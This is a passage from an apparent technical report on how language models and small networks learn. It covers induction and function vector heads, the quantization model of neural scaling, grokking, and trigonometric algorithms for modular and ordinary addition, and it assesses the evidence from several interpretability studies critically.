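The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the effect was harder to interpret because an ablated head may contribute through its effect on later MLPs. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models. They also had only about 15 training snapshots for those models, so two changes that seem simultaneous could have happened at different times.

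For large models, the researchers relied partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in the other language when the model translated a sentence. Another handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also copied random sequences, which fits the idea that they apply the same rule to more abstract information. But because the researchers selected these heads, the examples show what an induction head can do, not how much in-context learning depends on such heads.

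Induction heads may also explain an outlier that earlier researchers had found. One-layer transformers do not follow the scaling law that fits deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because one-layer models lack induction heads. Comparing the modified one-layer models with the scaling law would test this explanation.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The in-context score is one way to define in-context learning, but the term more often means few-shot learning, which is doing a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings and chose the score because it doesn't depend on a selection of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the choice of definition makes a large difference.

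They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a word's opposite. To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head gets a high score if this raises the probability of the right answer:

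function vector score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without)

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related, since in most models the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating many induction heads therefore removes some function vector heads as well.

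To separate the effects, they ablated induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function vector heads in place, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads, and compared the results with those from ablating random heads.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | In-context score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, keeping top function vector heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |
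| Function vector heads, keeping top induction heads | Falls substantially | Smaller effect, in models above 345 million parameters |

Without these exclusions, removing induction heads did lower few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Earlier studies had found the same, but Yin and Steinhardt think those results partly reflected the effect of function vector heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the difference grew with model size. Olsson and colleagues had their best causal evidence in small models, where this difference is smallest.

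Because of this exclusion, a head that both copies tokens and represents the task stays in place when the researchers remove the other induction heads. The test therefore shows that larger models can do without heads that mainly copy, but it leaves open whether the copying done by heads with both roles matters.

#### From induction heads to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had earlier been strong induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction.

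One explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change from one to the other may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is more divided. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy, which is hard to explain if accuracy depends on heads doing both.

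Few-shot accuracy begins to rise at around step 1,000, long before the function vector heads appear, so something else must cause the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidate. The few-shot results for finished models therefore do not rule out that induction heads are important earlier in training.

A direct test would prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function vector heads still appear. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) shows why this is difficult. Its experiments penalised the usual attention pattern during training, but some models learned to copy anyway by attending to a neighbouring position. Resetting the heads' parameters produced more induction heads than ordinary training did. When the researchers also reset the training algorithm's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

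#### Later work on both kinds of head

Several later studies build on function vector heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds them in much the same way, but sums their outputs on a single prompt instead of averaging over many. It then inserts the sum into a prompt without examples to test whether the model does the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If the cancellers work against the writers, as the names suggest, ablating both at once would measure only their net effect.

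There may also be more than two mechanisms. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum in the examples is off by one. It found heads that together add the extra 1, each supplying a different part of the operation. The heads are arranged much like an induction circuit, but they carry forward an operation instead of a token. They do not overlap with the function vector heads.

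The importance of a single induction head varies between models, even for plain copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models. In three of them (OPT-125m and two Pythia models), this hurt copying more than removing any of 24 random heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP in the same layer had about as large an effect as removing the head, or a larger one.

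Induction heads may be important in GPT-2 even if removing one has only a weak effect, since other heads may do the same work. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model in which two previous-token heads and two induction heads cooperate, so removing one induction head leaves the other in place. Researchers have to remove induction heads together to measure what they contribute as a group.

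### When a finding in one model holds in another

If the results differ between GPT-2 and Pythia, researchers need a way to decide which should apply to a third model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for this, or even for deciding when two networks have the same mechanism. He proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different networks may correspond.

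| Axis | What two mechanisms have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in similar layers, by number or by relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts of the network in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or shape in the space of parameters or activations |

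Trott treats having the same function as the minimum for two mechanisms to match, and the other four axes as further evidence. Mechanisms can match on one axis and differ on another. For example, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently from the usual kind. In these heads' circuits, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. These heads have the same function as ordinary induction heads but a different relation to the rest of the circuit.

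#### Previous-token attention in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token attention, the first step of the induction circuit. He used nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes: 14 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave every model sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for each head:

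score = average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it

In all four model sizes, the highest head score began to rise at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in the highest scores. Yin and Steinhardt's induction heads appeared at about the same step, and Olsson and colleagues saw the jump in their small models at a similar point, between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

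The position of the heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Someone who studied one seed and reported that its layer was the same in all of them would have been wrong about many of the others.

Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. Trott also regressed the starting point on model size and found the same trend in timing. The smallest models, with 14 million parameters, therefore count as late against the curve pooled over all four sizes, but a typical one is not late compared with other seeds of the same size.

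Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Such high correlations are unsurprising, because any two curves that stay low and then rise once at a similar time will correlate strongly. Trott also had few snapshots after step 1,000, so he could time the rise only roughly.

A more basic limit is that Trott measured only where heads attend, and a head can attend to the previous token without affecting the model's predictions. He did not ablate any heads, so the study can't establish that the 36 models use previous-token attention in the same way.

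Models from one family trained on the same data also can't show whether the timing holds elsewhere. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give a reason to expect that it won't. They analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that three directions in its parameter space account for the formation of an induction head. The time this takes grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the head take about four times as long to form. If the same holds in full language models, the bump came at step 1,000 because of how the Pythia models were trained, and longer training texts would delay it.

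### A smooth average made of many jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a baseline on which the bump is much less surprising. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum could be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum follows a power law:

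p_k ∝ k^−(α + 1)

Suppose that lacking any quantum costs the same extra loss on the tokens that need it. After a model has learned the first n, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is approximately

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N. The avoidable loss then falls as N^−α, which is the parameter term of the scaling laws at the start of this report. For a fixed dataset of D examples, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to D^(1/(α + 1)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α + 1)).

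With α = 1, for instance, learning the first quantum removes about 61% of the avoidable loss, and learning the hundredth removes about 0.006%. The smaller gain would be hard to notice in the average, like the gain on the rare task in Huang and colleagues' simple network.

On this view, jumps are ordinary and averaging hides most of them. The induction bump is visible because repetition is common in text. It would then still be an extreme case, because the jump is unusually large, but no longer a deviant one, because the baseline predicts jumps. The model also implies that searching for bumps in the average loss will find only mechanisms that improve predictions on a great deal of text. Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic, which would barely affect the overall curve even if a model learned it suddenly.

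#### Evidence from an artificial task

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that meets their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, a small network receives 100 bits and must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

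This shows that many jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but the researchers had put the separate skills into the data. Even in this setup, the average loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than 0.29, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates the effect of training steps.

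#### Evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that predicting the latter takes several quanta, which larger models acquire one after another.

A smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small steps, but this makes the theory hard to test, because any smooth curve could be explained that way. Michaud and colleagues admit that treating learning as gradual might be simpler. With only one training run per model size, the sharp drops could also be accidents of the random seed. Averaging each token's loss over many seeds would check this.

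"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tries to find the quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, directly. It takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and groups the ones that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The test excluded tokens that the model could predict by induction, partly because they were so common, so it did not cover the best-understood example of an ability that appears abruptly in training.

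If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta. The Pythia models' losses imply a slope of −1.08, and the groups had a slope of −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the two compatible, but with margins that wide, the agreement is weak support for the theory. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, almost three times the 0.083 measured from the losses. With ten times as many parameters, 58% of the avoidable loss would remain instead of 83%. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

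*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) provides better evidence that averaging can hide jumps. It studied a model learning addition and split changes in the loss by the direction in which the parameters moved. The model got better at carrying digits in sudden gains along particular directions, some after the overall loss had levelled off. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed none of these later gains. The finding covers only one arithmetic task, though, whereas the quantization model is a claim about everything a network learns.

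#### Objections and alternatives

A smooth scaling law is poor evidence for quanta, because other theories also predict one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives it from the statistics of text, such as the rate at which new words appear, without starting from a list of skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the quantization model by deriving a power law of subtasks, but suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

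Another objection is that skills depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quanta model treats quanta as independent, and that the groups found in practice often do not correspond to recognisable skills. Induction heads, for example, need a previous-token head, so how often text contains repetition can't by itself determine when a model learns to use it. Michaud and colleagues accept that a hierarchy of quanta might be more realistic.

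Researchers still use the model as a working theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on limited data. Both papers assume that quanta exist without testing whether they do.

Yin and Steinhardt's training curves come closer to testing whether models learn in discrete jumps. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off, as they should if induction is a quantum. Function vector scores climb slowly from about step 16,000 until the end of training, which looks more like gradual learning. But these curves average over many heads and have only eight snapshots each, so a series of small jumps could also look like a slow climb.

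## Networks that generalise long after memorising

As a network trains, it usually gets better at its training examples and at new ones at the same time. In grokking, it learns the training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer those too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in transformers with about 400,000 parameters that learned arithmetic tables.

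One table was for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96, so 95 + 4 = 2. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate its size, and it trained on half of the equations. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

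The baseline is that once a network has memorised its training examples, further training won't help it generalise. Power and colleagues note that practitioners were used to seeing only small gains this late in training. Under this baseline, the finished network should score about 1% on new examples, but it scored nearly 100%, a residual of about 99 points. Success had looked even less likely during training because the loss on new examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

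Power and colleagues set up this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They allowed ten times their usual number of steps and left out weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, though they had found it very helpful for generalisation. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for a network to generalise in the steps allowed. With more data, accuracy on training and new examples rose more closely together. For some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

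### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart one-layer transformers that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained each network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set) and generalised after about 10,000. They found that it adds two numbers, a and b, in three steps:

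1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and stores the angle's cosine and sine.
2. Its attention heads and MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle. The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

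cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For example, to work out 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The 5 is at 257.1° and the 4 is at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network reaches the same place with cosines and sines. These are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4, so

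cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. Each answer's score is the cosine of its distance from that angle, and 2 wins:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly above some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps go almost once around the circle. At k = 35, the right answer again scores 1, but the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0 for the wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, and networks from four other random seeds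 used three or four each, mostly different ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of such frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network start with more favourable random values than others.

### Ablating the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing frequencies from the network's answer scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, but it was already only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the gain makes no practical difference.

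Another ablation gives stronger evidence. If the account is right, the MLP should affect the answer through only ten directions in its activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73), so the network can't do the task without them. The account of individual neurons is less complete, since a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons but not in the other 79.

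### Changes before the jump

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues checked when during training the network had begun to use them. They defined two progress measures, which track the mechanism's growth even when accuracy isn't changing. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the answer scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them and less on memorised answers.

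| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network builds most of the mechanism while its accuracy on new examples is still poor. Meanwhile, the memorised answers add noise to the scores for new examples and hide the mechanism's contribution. Weight decay then removes the memorised part, because it needs larger parameters, and accuracy on new examples jumps.

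Whether grokking is sudden therefore depends on what researchers measure. Some jumps across model sizes disappeared when researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, but doing so doesn't remove the jump in grokking, because the ordinary loss on new examples also drops suddenly. Nanda and colleagues needed a measure based on the mechanism to see the gradual change.

Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network, so their method can't be used partway through training. Calculating the excluded loss for all 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest gave broadly similar results. This alternative still requires knowing that the network works with frequencies. They also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will come.

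### Shortening or removing the delay

The amount of training data strongly affects whether and when a network generalises. Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 epochs with 10% or 20% of the pairs. They grokked with 30–50% and generalised at once with 60% or more. In *Grokking*, when the training set was near the minimum size, one percentage point less data lengthened the median delay by 40–50% on one task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking also weakens with more inputs, when the network has to add three, four or five numbers instead of two.

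Nanda and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict repeated sequences. When every example was new, training and test loss dropped sharply together as induction heads formed. When they limited the training set to 512 examples, the network memorised them first and generalised later. So a mechanism can form abruptly without grokking, and generalisation is delayed when the network can memorise a small training set.

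Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the parameters, w, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. They propose that a network can fit its training examples at any size above some value w_c, but generalises well only near w_c. A network that starts too large will memorise quickly and generalise only after weight decay has shrunk it. If nothing else is changing the parameters, their size after time t is w₀e^(−γt), where w₀ is the starting size and γ is the strength of the weight decay. The network reaches w_c at

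t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay γ doubles the delay, and a network that starts at w_c has no delay. In transformers learning modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ over about two orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues also created and removed the delay. Networks that classify handwritten digits don't normally grok, but one did when it started with larger parameters and trained on 1,000 images instead of 60,000. Similar changes produced a delay on film reviews and molecular properties, though it was usually less dramatic than in arithmetic. To remove the delay, they started the modular-addition transformer with parameters at 0.8 times their usual size and held them at that size. Accuracy on training and new examples then rose almost together.

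The formula doesn't cover Power and colleagues' most famous run, which generalised without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, meaning methods that discourage memorising. Nanda and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that instabilities in the training algorithm can have the same effect as regularisation. For networks trained with weight decay, a baseline that includes data, weight decay and parameter size predicts much of the delay, so a network that groks is no longer much of an outlier.

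A long delay is also weak evidence of which mechanism a network has learned. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, which has no layers or attention heads. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric mechanism in networks that had generalised immediately. In three of the four networks trained on 60–90% of the pairs, the cosine scores explained 96–99% of the variance in the output. In the fourth they explained only 64%, so another mechanism may also contribute. The mechanism found in the unusual networks therefore seems to explain most of the ordinary ones as well.

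### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found another algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the algorithm described above the Clock. The Pizza places the numbers on the same kind of circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

In the earlier example, the point halfway between 5 and 4 is at 231.4°, at a distance of 0.90 from the centre. The point halfway between 0 and 2 is on the opposite side, at 51.4°, and 0.62 from the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 7 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and every other sum has a line of its own, so the line identifies the answer. The score for answer c is

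|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, so all the scores are weak. For example, 3 and 6 also add up to 2 modulo 7, but their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The right answer then leads by 0.08, compared with 0.38 in the Clock.

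Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform, the scores depended on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its output and the Clock formula 75%. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate attention strengths. The Pizza was more common below a threshold strength and the Clock above it, and the threshold was higher in wider networks.

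All of these networks had 100% accuracy, so no accuracy baseline could have identified the ones that used a different algorithm. Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. These figures probably understate how common circles are in standard transformers, because the criterion was strict and many of the networks had artificially weakened attention. Still, a correct description of one network could easily have been wrong for another.

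Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. It argues that a single abstract algorithm nevertheless describes the different circuits.

### Addition in language models

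Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three models trained on general text. They asked each model to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Ordinary addition doesn't return to 0 after a fixed number, as modular addition does, so circles alone aren't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the models' activations for each number with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a straight line along which the numbers increase. They call the combination a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit. For 37 + 48, adding the angles for 7 and 8 gives the angle for 5, the last digit of 85. The circle that repeats every 100 numbers puts 85 and 185 at the same point, but the line separates them.

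To test whether a model uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum. They then replaced the new number's activations with the helix's approximation of the original number's activations, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the original number's real activations, and with an approximation from principal component analysis that had as many dimensions as the helix.

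| Task | Real activations | Helix | PCA summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

*Largest rise in the right answer's score at any layer.*

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. The PCA summary did better on the last three tasks, which means the activations contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

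Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the final position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. How the MLPs combine the two helices is still unknown. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but could not find the multiplications these would require. When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

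The evidence is weaker for other models and for wrong answers. The helix for a + b had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Gemma 2 9B processes each digit as a separate token, so it would need extra steps to combine the digits. All the replacement experiments used sums that the models got right, so they provide little evidence about the fifth of sums that GPT-J gets wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models in 2024 and concluded instead that the models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics in individual neurons and no single algorithm. The two accounts may overlap. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum could be part of a Clock, but someone studying it alone might describe it as following a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use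 together.

The helix results come from finished models, so they don't show whether the helix appeared long after the models had memorised particular sums. The Clock was first found in networks that grokked, but a language model could learn it without that delay.

### Grokking during pretraining

Language models train on most of their text only once, which makes the original kind of grokking unlikely. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a continuous supply of new five-digit sums, its training and test loss fell together, but it grokked when they trained it on only 700 sums.

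Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They had to redefine memorisation and generalisation. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by the model's benchmark score after a little extra training to follow instructions.

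Li and colleagues found no single delay between memorising and generalising for the whole model. They then grouped training texts by when the model memorised them, and benchmark questions by when its answers became correct and stayed correct. They paired each group of texts with a group of questions on similar content. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose sharply some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

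The sharp rise comes at least partly from how the questions were sorted. Suppose a tenth of the questions on a benchmark become permanently correct at each of ten snapshots. Overall accuracy then rises in a straight line, but if the questions are grouped by the snapshot at which they become permanently correct, each group's accuracy jumps to 100% at its own snapshot. Sorting by outcome can therefore create jumps, although an average can also hide real ones, as in the previous section.

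The sorting doesn't explain the delay, which could arise simply because the questions are harder than their matching texts. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can have low loss on a text it hasn't yet read, because it has learned from similar texts. That is already a form of generalisation, so the change they describe may not be a switch from memorising to generalising.

Their evidence from inside the network is more interesting. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a set of texts had settled, the paths that different texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike, and this correlated strongly with benchmark scores. But paths and scores could both change simply because training continues, and with ten snapshots almost any two steady trends will correlate. Researchers could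 test the link by fixing the choice of experts partway through training and checking whether scores still improve.
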